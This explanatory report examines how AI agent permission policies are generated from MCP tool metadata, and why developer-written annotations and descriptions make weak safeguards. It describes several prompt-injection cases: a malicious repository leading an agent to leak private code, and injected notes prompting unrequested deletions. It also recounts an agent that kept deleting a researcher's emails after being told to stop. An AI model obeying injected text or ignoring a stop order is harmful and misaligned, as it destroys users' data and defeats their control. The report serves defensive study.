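# AI agent permissions generated from the tools they are meant to limit

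## What does it mean to generate an agent's permissions from its tools?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, which are functions that read data or act on the world, such as by searching files, sending email or deleting a record. A permission policy is a set of rules for those calls. It lets some run, holds others until a person approves them, and blocks the rest. Agents increasingly use tools written by other people, often from many suppliers at once. To write a policy by hand, a developer has to find out what each tool does and decide how far to trust it. Developers have therefore started to generate policies from material that comes with the tools, such as descriptions, labels and lists of required resources. This saves a great deal of work, but how tightly the policy restricts a tool then depends on information from that tool's supplier.

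### How an agent calls a tool

Agents and tools commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted mechanism for this purpose. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a count of these servers in the tens of thousands. Some servers run on the user's own machine. Others run on their developer's infrastructure, and the user's software reaches them over the internet. The host is the application that runs the model and connects to the servers, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code or the assistant Claude Desktop (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

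Suppose a user has connected a document server named `docs` and asks the agent for the text of last year's lease. The server offers three tools: `search_docs`, `convert_pdf` and `delete_doc`. The exchange runs as follows.

1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool.
2. The host combines these definitions with those from any other servers and places them in the model's context, the text from which the model works.
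3. The model reads the definitions alongside the user's request and proposes a call. The proposal is a short structured message with the name of a tool, here `search_docs`, and its arguments, here the search term "lease". The model runs nothing itself.
4. The host intercepts the proposal and, if it lets the call through, forwards it to the server as a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs its code and returns a result, here a list of matching files, which the host adds to the model's context.

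The model may then propose `convert_pdf` for the file it found, and the cycle repeats until the model has a final answer or the host stops it, for instance after too many calls. Permissions matter when the host has received a proposed call but has not yet forwarded it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call.

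### What the host and the model can see

The definitions that the server returns are its tool metadata. For `delete_doc` the definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_doc",
  "title": "Delete a document",
  "description": "Permanently deletes one document from the user's library.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": { "type": "string", "description": "Location of the document" }
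    },
    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The name identifies the tool, and a call must repeat it exactly. The title is a label people see on screen. The description explains in ordinary language what the tool does and when to use it, and the model relies on it heavily when choosing between tools. The input schema lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types, so software can reject a malformed call. Annotations are short machine-readable statements about the tool's behaviour, in this case that it can destroy something. A definition may also contain icons and an output schema, which specifies the form of the result.

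The server's developer writes all of this metadata. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority verifies that names and descriptions fully cover a tool's effects. The protocol doesn't compare them with the code either. The model plans from the metadata alone, a limitation that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a visibility gap in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. The host normally sees only the metadata too. A remote server's code never reaches the user's machine. Someone could read a local server's files, and many servers publish their source, but `tools/list` doesn't return any code.

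For the document server, the gap matters in one case out of three:

| Tool | What the metadata states | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | Searches the user's documents and changes nothing | Exactly that |
| `convert_pdf` | Converts a PDF to text on this computer | Uploads the PDF to an outside conversion service and returns the text |
| `delete_doc` | Deletes a document; annotated as destructive | Exactly that |

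This can happen without a dishonest developer. Perhaps an early version of `convert_pdf` worked locally, and the developer later switched to a web service with better results but forgot to update the description. Shi and colleagues call any such mismatch a description-code inconsistency, whether it comes from stale documentation, careless wording or intent. One type they identify is the undisclosed transfer of sensitive data to outside parties.

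### Writing a policy and enforcing it

A policy defines what an agent may do, and enforcement blocks everything else. A user could write "never delete anything without asking me" into the agent's instructions, and the model would usually comply, but nothing would stop it if it didn't. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

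Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, states that the application, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries but not what the application allows. Users can write allow, ask and deny rules. The application checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule.

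The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no such mechanism. Its *Architecture* (2026) assigns security policy and user consent to the host, and host developers have to build the enforcement. They or others can put it in several places.

The most familiar control is the host's approval prompt, which shows the user a proposed call and waits for an answer. Its weakness is that it relies on the user's attention. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

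A program can also check each call against written rules before it goes out. The check may run in the host or in a proxy, a separate program between the host and the server. Yan built a proxy that labels each tool when the server first lists it, stores the labels, and later forwards each call, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to the matching rule. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) lists two research systems that take the same basic approach: AgentSpec, which applies rules that users write, and Progent, which applies programmable privilege policies to tool calls. Such a check can inspect the tool's name and arguments, but not what the server does after it receives them.

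A sandbox works at a lower level. It encloses the server itself and limits which files, network addresses and other resources the server's code can reach, whatever its tools are called. Without one, a local server generally inherits the operating-system privileges of the agent that launched it, so a document server could read the user's password files. Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound runs each server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges. The policy is in a separate manifest file, which lists the capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or opening network connections. The user then approves particular directories and addresses. This only works where the user controls the machine the server runs on, so a container on the user's laptop can't limit a remote service.

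Even perfect enforcement doesn't fix a bad policy. For example, if a sandbox has a rule that permits all network traffic, it will let all of that traffic through.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Two design principles that computer scientists set down in the 1970s are still the usual standard for a good policy. One of them, the principle of least privilege, is that every program and every user should hold only the permissions needed for the current job. This limits the damage when something goes wrong and reduces the number of programs an investigator has to examine afterwards.

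Agents make the principle harder to follow. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to the code-hosting site GitHub through an MCP server. If the user logs in with a common type of broad access token, the agent gets roughly 40 tools that work on any repository open to that user, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository, so the rest is over-privilege. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and a policy that exactly fits the first task would block it.

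Excess permissions matter because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Language models cannot reliably tell these instructions from the user's own, so an agent may carry them out with whatever permissions it holds. Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented the attack.

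Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a policy should be an allowlist, which permits only what it lists, because its mistakes are easier to notice. If an allowlist omits a tool that the user needs, the tool fails and the user complains, but if a blocklist, which permits everything it doesn't list, omits a dangerous tool, everything appears to work. Yan's proxy follows the same reasoning by sending a call to the user instead of running it automatically when a rule is missing or the program that labels the tools is unsure of its answer.

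Fail-safe defaults protect against omissions. They do nothing about an entry that is on the list and should not be.

### The document server's policy

Writing policies by hand has problems besides the labour. Yan asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set standing rules covering spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions still had to be made one at a time, and it blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action individually. A security engineer would presumably do better, but most people who use agents are not security engineers, which makes it appealing to have software draft the rules.

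A policy generator is a program or language model that writes a policy from evidence. The evidence can be the user's request, the server's source code, or tool metadata. Progent can have a language model draft rules from the user's request, and Bühler and colleagues generate manifests from the source code. Tool metadata is the easiest to use because the host has it once the server responds to `tools/list`, and it comes in the same format from every server.

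A very simple generator might follow an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), in a blog post by its maintainers: approve read-only tools automatically, and ask for confirmation before destructive ones. Add a rule that tools which work only on the user's computer may also run freely, and a default that blocks anything unlisted, and the generator would produce this allowlist for the document server:

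```text
allow   docs / search_docs     described as read-only
allow   docs / convert_pdf     described as local conversion
ask     docs / delete_doc      annotated as destructive
block   everything else
```

The policy is hard to fault as a reading of the metadata, because it is short, refuses by default, and requires a person to approve calls to the one tool labelled dangerous. The agent then finds the lease and proposes `convert_pdf`. The tool name and path are valid and the call matches an allow rule, so the host forwards it. Without any component malfunctioning or anyone injecting a prompt, the server sends the lease, with the user's address and bank details, to a company the user has never heard of.

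This example involves four kinds of permission. The declared permission is what the metadata describes, which is to read one file and convert it on this computer. The actual permission is what the code can do, which is to read the file and send it elsewhere. The needed permission is what the user's task requires, and extracting the text of a lease requires no more than the declared permission. The granted permission is what the policy allows, which is any call to `convert_pdf`, including everything its code does. Anyone who audits the allowlist against the metadata will conclude that it satisfies least privilege, because the grant appears to match the declaration and the declaration matches the need. An auditor would have to compare the grant with the code to find the excess privilege.

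Changing the second rule from "allow" to "ask" would help less than it seems to. The approval prompt can show the user the tool's name, the path of the lease and the description, but the description is wrong. The MCP specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the maintainers' post warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The same caution applies to descriptions, since the same developer writes them. But a generator that works from metadata alone can't act on the warning without ignoring its only evidence. It receives short, modest descriptions of both `search_docs` and `convert_pdf`, and it doesn't read the code, which is where the two tools differ.

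## When does a tool's own declaration restrict it, and when does it spare it a check?

The document server's allowlist failed because `convert_pdf` does more than its description states. How much harm such a mismatch causes depends on how the host uses the description, since one kind of policy built from it would block the upload and another would allow it.

### Four sets of permissions

Write D, A, N and G for the declared, actual, needed and granted permissions, each treated as a set of actions. For the lease:

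```text
N = { read the lease }
D = { read the lease }
A = { read the lease, send it to a conversion service }
```

Least privilege means granting a tool exactly the permissions the user's task needs. A generator that works from tool metadata has no information about those needs or about the tool's actual behavior. It reads the permissions the tool declares and, in the simplest case, grants all of them. The result is least privilege only if the declared permissions happen to match the needed ones, and the metadata can't establish that because the needs depend on the user's request.

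N also changes from one request to the next, so *SkillScope* (2026), a study of skills (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads), defines over-privilege relative to the user's task. Sending the lease to an outside address is excessive when the user only wants its text, but required when the user asks the agent to forward it to a solicitor. The developer wrote the metadata before either request, so it can't show which one the user will make.

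A description-code inconsistency is a gap between D and A. Correcting every description would close that gap but not the one between D and N.

### Limits and exemptions

A declaration works as a limit when the host, or a sandbox around the server, allows only what the developer declared. The container that Bühler and colleagues put around a server works this way. Only actions in both A and D (A ∩ D) can take place. Developers are tempted to declare too much, because declaring too little breaks the tool and soon brings complaints from users, while declaring too much causes no problem that the developer notices.

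A declaration works as an exemption when the host skips a check, such as an approval prompt, for tools that their developers have declared harmless. The document server's allowlist did this for the tools described as read-only or local. Once the call goes through, the server runs all of its code, so everything in A can happen regardless of what is in D. Developers therefore have an incentive to declare too little, because disclosing an upload would subject the tool to repeated approval prompts that it would otherwise avoid.

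Suppose two users each run the document server on their own laptop. One puts it in a sandbox that enforces the declaration. The other uses an approval rule that lets tools declared as local and read-only run freely and requires a person's approval for all others. The table shows what happens to `convert_pdf` under three declarations.

| Declaration | Sandbox built from it | Approval rule built from it |
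|---|---|---|
| Reads the chosen file (too narrow) | Blocks the upload, so the conversion fails | Runs the call unasked, and the lease leaves the laptop |
| Reads the chosen file and sends it to one named service (accurate) | Allows the upload to that service | Asks the user |
| Reads all files and uses any network address (too broad) | Allows everything | Asks the user |

With the narrow declaration, the sandbox protects the lease even though the description is false, while the approval rule fails on the same description. With the broad declaration, the sandbox has nothing to block, because A lies entirely inside D and A ∩ D is just A. If the developer later added code that copied the user's password files to a server abroad, the sandbox would allow that too. Bühler and colleagues concede that access control cannot prevent attacks that stay within the enforced policy. A person reading the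 declaration might well object that a PDF converter doesn't need access to every file on the laptop, but that is a judgement about N, which depends on knowing what a PDF converter is for.

A generated policy can therefore restrict a tool's code to what the tool declares, but it can't show that the declaration matches the user's need. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol draw a related distinction between hints and contracts. They argue that an annotation that is valuable only when true should be a contract, enforced by the authorisation layer or the runtime. Such enforcement would fix the problem in the first row of the table but not the one in the third.

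Some evidence suggests that enforcement changes the errors developers make. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa voice skills, where platforms enforced permissions and developers typically requested more than they needed. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 agent skills from two marketplaces. A skill's author can list tools in a field named `allowed-tools`, which removes the approval prompts for those tools but restricts nothing. Of the 770 skills that listed any tools, 457 left out something the skill could do and 304 listed something it had no apparent use for. These counts include 157 skills that made both errors, while 166 made neither.

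Understatement was the more common error, as one would expect where omissions break nothing. Leaving a tool off the list gained no freedom, because in this format only listed tools skip the prompt. A short list can only mislead a reviewer, so it would be wrong to read the 457 cases as attempts at evasion. The figures come from a scanner that the researchers' own company built, and there was no outside data to validate its labels.

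### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted supplier. The code consumer, who runs the program, first publishes a safety policy that states which operations a program may perform and under what conditions. The supplier compiles the program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer then computes a logical formula, the verification condition, from the delivered code. If that formula is provable, the code obeys the policy. A small checker confirms that the attached proof proves this exact formula, and the program can then run at full speed without further checks.

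The supplier provides the evidence, much as a tool's developer does, but has no control over what the evidence must establish. The consumer chooses the policy and derives the formula to be proved from the code that will run, so a proof about a different program or a weaker policy fails. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. If A is the set of actions the code can take and P is the set the user's policy permits, a valid proof establishes that A ⊆ P without relying on the supplier's description of the program.

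Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), had already applied the method to the kernel, the core of an operating system. One use was packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and pick out the network traffic an application wants. The policy kept each filter's memory accesses within the packet and a small scratch area. Because the proofs made run-time checks unnecessary, the filters ran ten times faster than equivalents in the interpreted language then in common use. Producing the proofs was the hard part. Necula doubted that this way of generating them would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers could eventually produce proofs as they translated code.

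### Model-carrying code

Six years later, *Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) replaced the proof with a model of the program's behaviour, which is easier to produce than a proof. The method has five steps.

1. The supplier runs the program on test cases while software records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, for example, or connect to a network. The software condenses the record into a model of which calls the program makes, on which resources and in what order.
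2. The user receives the program with its model and chooses a security policy.
3. Before the program runs, a verifier checks that the policy allows every behaviour in the model.
4. If the policy forbids some of them, the verifier lists all the conflicts at once. The user can discard the program or relax the policy.
5. While the program runs, a monitor intercepts its system calls and aborts it if it departs from the model.

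B[X] is the set of behaviours that X covers, where X is the program (A), the supplier's model (M) or the user's policy (P). Step 3 establishes B[M] ⊆ B[P], and step 5 maintains B[A] ⊆ B[M]. It follows that B[A] ⊆ B[P], so the program stays within the user's policy even if the supplier's model is wrong.

The model is a declaration enforced as a limit, and it is also checked against a policy that the supplier didn't write. One policy in the paper forbids network connections after a program has read a sensitive file. If the developer of `convert_pdf` supplied a model of the current version, the verifier would report a violation before the first run, because the tool reads a document and then connects to the internet. If the developer supplied a model of the old, local version, the verifier would find no conflict, but the monitor would abort the program when it tried to connect.

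Sekar and colleagues tried the method on three programs. A PDF viewer had no conflicts with an ordinary sandbox policy. An instant messenger conflicted with a policy of no file access because it used two settings files in the user's home directory, so the researchers relaxed the policy to permit those two. A web log analyser created so many files that a monitor asking about each one would have prompted the user close to 100 times. The verifier condensed these prompts into a short list, which the researchers also allowed. In both conflicts the researchers changed the policy to suit the program, so the user's protection depended on somebody looking at the request and finding it reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that this takes some knowledge of security, and suggest that administrators choose policies for users who lack it.

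### From programs to described tools

Both designs compare precisely defined sets of behaviours, and an ordinary-language description doesn't define such a set. "Converts a PDF to text" doesn't specify whether the tool may upload anything. A language model may often guess correctly what the developer meant, but a guess doesn't give a verifier a precise claim to prove. The structured parts of the metadata are exact, but they don't cover uploads either. An input schema defines the arguments a tool accepts but not its effects. The annotation `readOnlyHint` covers only whether a tool modifies its environment, so a developer could honestly apply it to a tool that uploads private files.

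The designs also require access to the program. In Necula's design, the consumer computes the verification condition from the code, and in model-carrying code, a monitor intercepts the program's system calls. The user of a remote MCP server has neither the server's code nor access to its system calls.

The user's independent policy is the hardest part to carry over to agents. A fixed policy suited a PDF viewer in 2003 because the viewer did one job, but an agent gets a new job with every request, and few users will write a formal policy for each. Hosts tend to start from the supplier's side instead and, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out, accept the server's entire tool list on trust. If a generator then writes the policy from the same metadata, P is identical to D, and every tool passes step 3 because the comparison only checks that D ⊆ D.

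Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) revive Necula's idea for agents in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. The parties write a contract in a formal language. For a family trip, it might cap spending at €2,000 and allow the passport to be sent only to the consulate. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the contract will hold throughout the call, and a gatekeeper program called the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. In the paper's example, an email contains an injected instruction to send the passport to another address. No valid proof exists for that call, so the Airlock blocks it. AI systems can now write many such proofs, which removes much of the labour that held back the older method.

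The remaining problem is knowing what the tools do. Each proof covers every outcome allowed by a formal model of the tool, and Ciliberto and colleagues warn that "a wrong model could invalidate safety in practice". If a model wrongly showed `convert_pdf` keeping the file on the laptop, an agent could prove that the call keeps the lease private. The Airlock would accept this logically flawless proof, and the lease would go to the conversion service. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to review the evidence for each model before they sign. They also note that enforcement cannot repair a contract that fails to express what the parties intended.

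### Is an imperfect policy better than none?

A practical developer might reply that the usual alternative to a generated policy is no policy at all, not a formal proof, and that even a flawed policy may look quite good by comparison.

The reply is largely right about limits. Without a sandbox, a server's code can do everything in A, and with one it can do only what is in A ∩ D, which is never more. A careless declaration may make the sandbox useless, but it can't make it worse than having no sandbox unless having one leads the user to trust servers they would otherwise have avoided.

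The effect of letting a tool's own declaration exempt it from a check depends on what the host did before. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and agent development kits and found that 32 have no approval step by default. They paired 269 destructive tools, sampled from the official registry of MCP servers, with each of the 25 finished applications in the group. In 60.7% of pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the tool would run with no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowers this to 47.5%. If every application asked before each call except those to tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Nobody has verified these annotations, but most of this large reduction comes from prompting by default when a tool has none.

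The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose metadata marks them as safe. Across all 41 hosts, the share rises to at least 10.6% when Yao and colleagues include destructive tools that their automated search missed. Seven of the hosts already prompt before ordinary calls. If a host prompts before every call, the same rule could only remove checks.

Yao and colleagues also assume an honest server. Their figures describe annotations that developers wrote when marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts. If hosts adopted the rule, a false "non-destructive" label would spare a developer's users some prompts, so there is no reason to expect the 5.4% to hold.

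The rule would also produce many more prompts. The application would ask the user in 82.6% of pairs involving a tool that the researchers' search had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, up from 32.5%. Approval prompts already depend on the user's attention, and someone who has clicked through many harmless requests may well click through the one that deletes a folder.

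## How do hosts turn tool annotations into approval rules?

Yao and colleagues propose that applications ask before every call by default, unless the tool's annotations mark it as safe. This rule is simple to program because an annotation is either true or false, whereas software would have to interpret a description. Since March 2025, MCP has included four annotations that describe a tool's behaviour.

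### Four hints and their defaults

Each name ends in "Hint" because nothing guarantees that the value is accurate. The table shows what the hints mean, what a host should assume when a server omits them, and how the Model Context Protocol's maintainers suggest using them.

| Hint | Meaning when true | If omitted | Possible use when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | Skip the approval prompt |
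| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it | true | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended range of outside parties | true | Check the output for hostile content |

`destructiveHint` applies only to tools that modify something, and it doesn't cover changes that only add something. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly set the hint to false for a tool that can email a lease to a stranger. `openWorldHint` is unclear in some cases. The maintainers note that "external" might mean outside a company's network or outside a single machine, and the developer of `convert_pdf`, which contacts one conversion company, could defend either value.

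The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A host should treat a tool without annotations as one that modifies things, may destroy them, can't safely repeat a call and reaches outside parties. For a host that follows these defaults, warnings such as `destructiveHint: true` on `delete_doc` add almost nothing. Reassuring values do change its behaviour, so annotations work almost entirely as exemptions, and developers have an incentive to understate their tools' risks.

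The 28 July 2026 revision of the specification did not change any of this. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions and of the opening handshake between host and server, along with many smaller changes, but it lists no changes to the four hints. The specification still requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, is stricter and says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

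### The dispute over untrusted hints

During the review of the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wrote that tool annotations would be very useful if a client could trust them, but wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title shown on screen. According to Model Context Protocol, the compromise was to call every annotation a hint, require clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how far to trust a given server's hints.

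The host's developer must then decide which servers to trust. An enterprise that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their annotations, while someone who has just installed a server from the internet has little. The maintainers report that most clients don't make this distinction and treat installation as a sign of trust. When a user installs the document server to find an old lease, these clients also trust every annotation it supplies.

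Hosmer's position is safer in a host that asks before every call, because ignoring the annotations there gives the user more prompts but no less protection. In a host that never asks, it offers no protection, because the host ignores warnings too. Such a host could do better by acting only on unfavourable labels. A dishonest developer has little reason to mark a harmless tool as destructive, so the host can trust that label and ask for approval. This would catch `delete_doc` but miss any dangerous tool that its developer had not labelled.

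The maintainers argue that a policy engine, a program that applies rules to each call, can use untrusted hints as one input among several. Their example is a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. If `convert_pdf` carried `openWorldHint: true`, that rule would stop the upload after the agent had read the lease. If the developer had left the hint at false from when the tool converted files locally, the rule wouldn't stop the upload. The maintainers say the hints needn't be perfectly trustworthy if the engine checks them against other signals. That is true, but the protection then comes from those other signals. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for anything that has to be guaranteed.

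When the maintainers wrote their post, five proposals for more annotations were open, including a joint proposal from GitHub and OpenAI staff for trust and sensitivity labels. The July changes include none of the five. An interest group now works on them, but its Model Context Protocol charter allows it only to make recommendations. Among other questions, the maintainers ask whether each proposed annotation needs trust to be useful. They observe that a wrong title does little harm, but a host cannot act on `readOnlyHint` from an untrusted server.

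### Codex CLI and VS Code

Some hosts act on it anyway. Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, bases its default decision for MCP tools on annotations. Yao and colleagues traced the rule in its source code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that a destructive annotation always triggers an approval request, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. In outline:

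```text
if destructiveHint is true                          ask
else if readOnlyHint is true                        run
else if destructiveHint and openWorldHint are false run
otherwise                                           ask
```

According to Yao and colleagues, VS Code asks for approval before ordinary MCP calls, but not before calls to tools marked read-only or to servers it runs in a sandbox. Software enforces the sandbox's limits, but the read-only exemption depends on the developer labeling the tool accurately.

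Here is how the two rules would treat the document server, with several sets of annotations that its developer might supply:

| Tool and annotations | Codex CLI | VS Code, no sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| `search_docs`: read-only, closed-world | Runs | Runs |
| `convert_pdf`, out of date: read-only, closed-world | Runs | Runs |
| `convert_pdf`, corrected: read-only, open-world | Runs | Runs |
| `convert_pdf`: no annotations | Asks | Asks |
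| `delete_doc`: destructive | Asks | Asks |
| `delete_doc`, mislabelled: non-destructive, closed-world | Runs | Asks |
| `delete_doc`, contradictory: read-only and destructive | Asks | Runs |

The third row is the most troubling because nobody has made a mistake. Once the developer moved the conversion online, `openWorldHint` had to be true to be accurate, but `readOnlyHint` could stay true because uploading a copy of the lease doesn't modify the original. Both hosts would still run the call without asking. Requiring a tool to be both read-only and local before skipping the prompt would have caught the upload, but neither host does this. The user would have had more protection if the developer had left `convert_pdf` unannotated instead of annotating it accurately.

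The last two rows show why small differences between rules matter. Codex treats tools labelled non-destructive and closed-world as safe, so it lets a tool that only adds a tag to a document run without asking the user, but it does the same for the mislabelled `delete_doc`. VS Code doesn't have this exemption. When a tool is labelled both read-only and destructive, VS Code follows the read-only label, while Codex follows the destructive one.

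Codex used to require approval in far fewer cases. Before a source code change titled *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)*, it did so only if `readOnlyHint` was explicitly false and either the destructive or the open-world hint was explicitly true. The document server's metadata sets only `destructiveHint: true` for `delete_doc`. Because `readOnlyHint` is missing, the older function would have allowed the deletion without a prompt. After the change, a destructive label was enough to require approval, but a tool with no hints set still needed none, contrary to the specification's defaults. By the time Yao and colleagues read the code, Codex required approval for those tools too.

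Users can override the annotations. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a page of its developer documentation, describes approval settings for whole servers and for single tools. Someone who wanted to approve everything the document server does except searches could write:

```toml
[mcp_servers.docs]
default_tools_approval_mode = "prompt"

[mcp_servers.docs.tools.search_docs]
approval_mode = "approve"
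```

Here the user, not the server's developer, decides which tools can run without a prompt, and `convert_pdf` would need approval whatever its annotations. But the user has to know enough about the tools to choose, and the prompt would still show a misleading description. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an optional mode called "writes", which runs tools declared read-only and prompts for approval of the rest. This closes the gap in the table's sixth row but does not change the third.

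OpenAI also lets users delegate approval requests to a reviewer agent, a second model that evaluates them. Its instructions cover data exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data to outsiders), so it might well reject a request to send a lease with bank details to an unknown company. But according to OpenAI, the reviewer evaluates only actions that already need approval. A read-only label on `convert_pdf` therefore removes both the user's approval prompt and the reviewer's check.

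The `allowed-tools` field in agent skills, which Pandey and colleagues examined, removes approval prompts more directly than annotations do. An annotation describes a tool, and the host decides whether to prompt the user. With `allowed-tools`, a skill's author lists tools that can run without a prompt, including tools somebody else wrote, such as the host's own command shell. Because the field's name suggests a security allowlist, a reviewer could easily mistake these exemptions for a list of the only tools the skill can use.

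### What most hosts do

Codex CLI and VS Code are unusual. Yao and colleagues found no default approval step in 32 hosts, made up of 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 development kits. Of the other nine applications, seven ask before ordinary calls, Codex decides from annotations, and Qwen Code has a language model classify each call. A destructive label changes nothing outside Codex and Qwen Code, because the hosts that ask would ask anyway and the others ignore the label.

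An AI coding agent read each host's source code to trace how it handles a tool call. A second agent, from another company, repeated the work for 20 hosts and agreed on every outcome. The researchers also ran seven hosts against a small test server, and the results matched the source-code findings except for one detail in one host.

A missing prompt in the host would matter less if servers requested confirmation themselves. MCP allows this through elicitation, in which the host relays a server's question to the user. To find out how often this happens, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry of MCP servers, the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 drawn at random. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models labelled a sample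 of tools, and a third settled disagreements. Two people then checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. They were somewhat less inclined to call an action destructive, because some actions, such as renaming a project, could be undone.

The study estimates that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 95%. About 70% have neither a confirmation nor a destructive annotation, and 20% have only the annotation, though this split is uncertain. Most of the rest require a confirmation flag that the model can set itself. Few tools use elicitation, and those that do can often run without an answer. Of 168 destructive tools that ask the user by default, 130 can still run if the host cannot relay the question. For 30 of these, the server proceeds without an answer, and for the other 100 it accepts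 a flag from the model instead.

Tool servers and makers of development kits each seem to expect someone else to handle approval. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Kit makers leave approval to whoever builds an application with the kit, and 12 of the 16 kits offer an approval option or a place to insert one.

Yao and colleagues combined the two sides by pairing destructive tools with applications. The application asks the user in 31.9% of pairs. The server asks in 2.9% and refuses in 0.4%, and Qwen Code's classifier accounts for another 3.9%. No approval is enforced in 60.7% of pairs, or 74.9% when development kits are included. The 60.7% and 74.9% figures depend heavily on the choice of hosts, because they nearly equal the share of hosts without an approval step. They also give every host the same weight,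 so they don't measure the share of users affected or of actual calls that go unapproved.

In a live test of an attack, the user asked the agent to list notes and delete one called "old draft". The tool that listed the notes returned the titles, followed by an injected instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The researchers ran the test through four development kits with five inexpensive models. On the version of the server whose only safeguard was an annotation marking the deletion tool as destructive, four of the five models attempted the injected deletion, 180 times in total, and every attempt succeeded. The annotation was accurate, but no software between the model and the server acted on it.

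### Asking unless the tool is annotated as safe

Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their behaviour. The table gives their results for the 25 applications, in percent. The last column covers tools that their automated search had flagged as possibly destructive but that were not.

| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User asked about a non-destructive tool |
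|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 0.7 | 32.5 |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Every host asks unless a tool is annotated read-only or non-destructive | 5.4 | 0.7 | 82.6 |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0 | 71.0 | 32.5 |

Relaying servers' questions to the user achieves little because so few servers send any. If every destructive tool required an answer before running, none would run without approval, but the tools would stop working in most hosts, which can't relay the question. They would fail even when the host had already asked the user, because the server can't detect this.

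The third change brings the unapproved share to 5.4% on each of the 41 hosts, because the result no longer depends on how each host behaves. The 10.6% figure for all hosts includes destructive tools that the search had missed. It is a minimum, because the researchers assumed that tools their software never found have no annotations and would therefore trigger a prompt.

The study assumes that servers are honest, so the reassuring labels behind the 5.4% are mistakes or differences in definition. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but `destructiveHint` distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, and the maintainers advise developers to set it to false for the latter. A developer who followed that advice for a tool that sends email would exempt it from the approval prompt. Codex's rule handles this case better because a non-destructive tool must also be closed-world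 to run without approval. Yao and colleagues instead suggest skipping the prompt only for read-only tools and accepting the additional interruptions.

### How many tools carry annotations?

The rise in unnecessary prompts comes largely from tools whose developers never annotated them. Two other studies counted how common those are.

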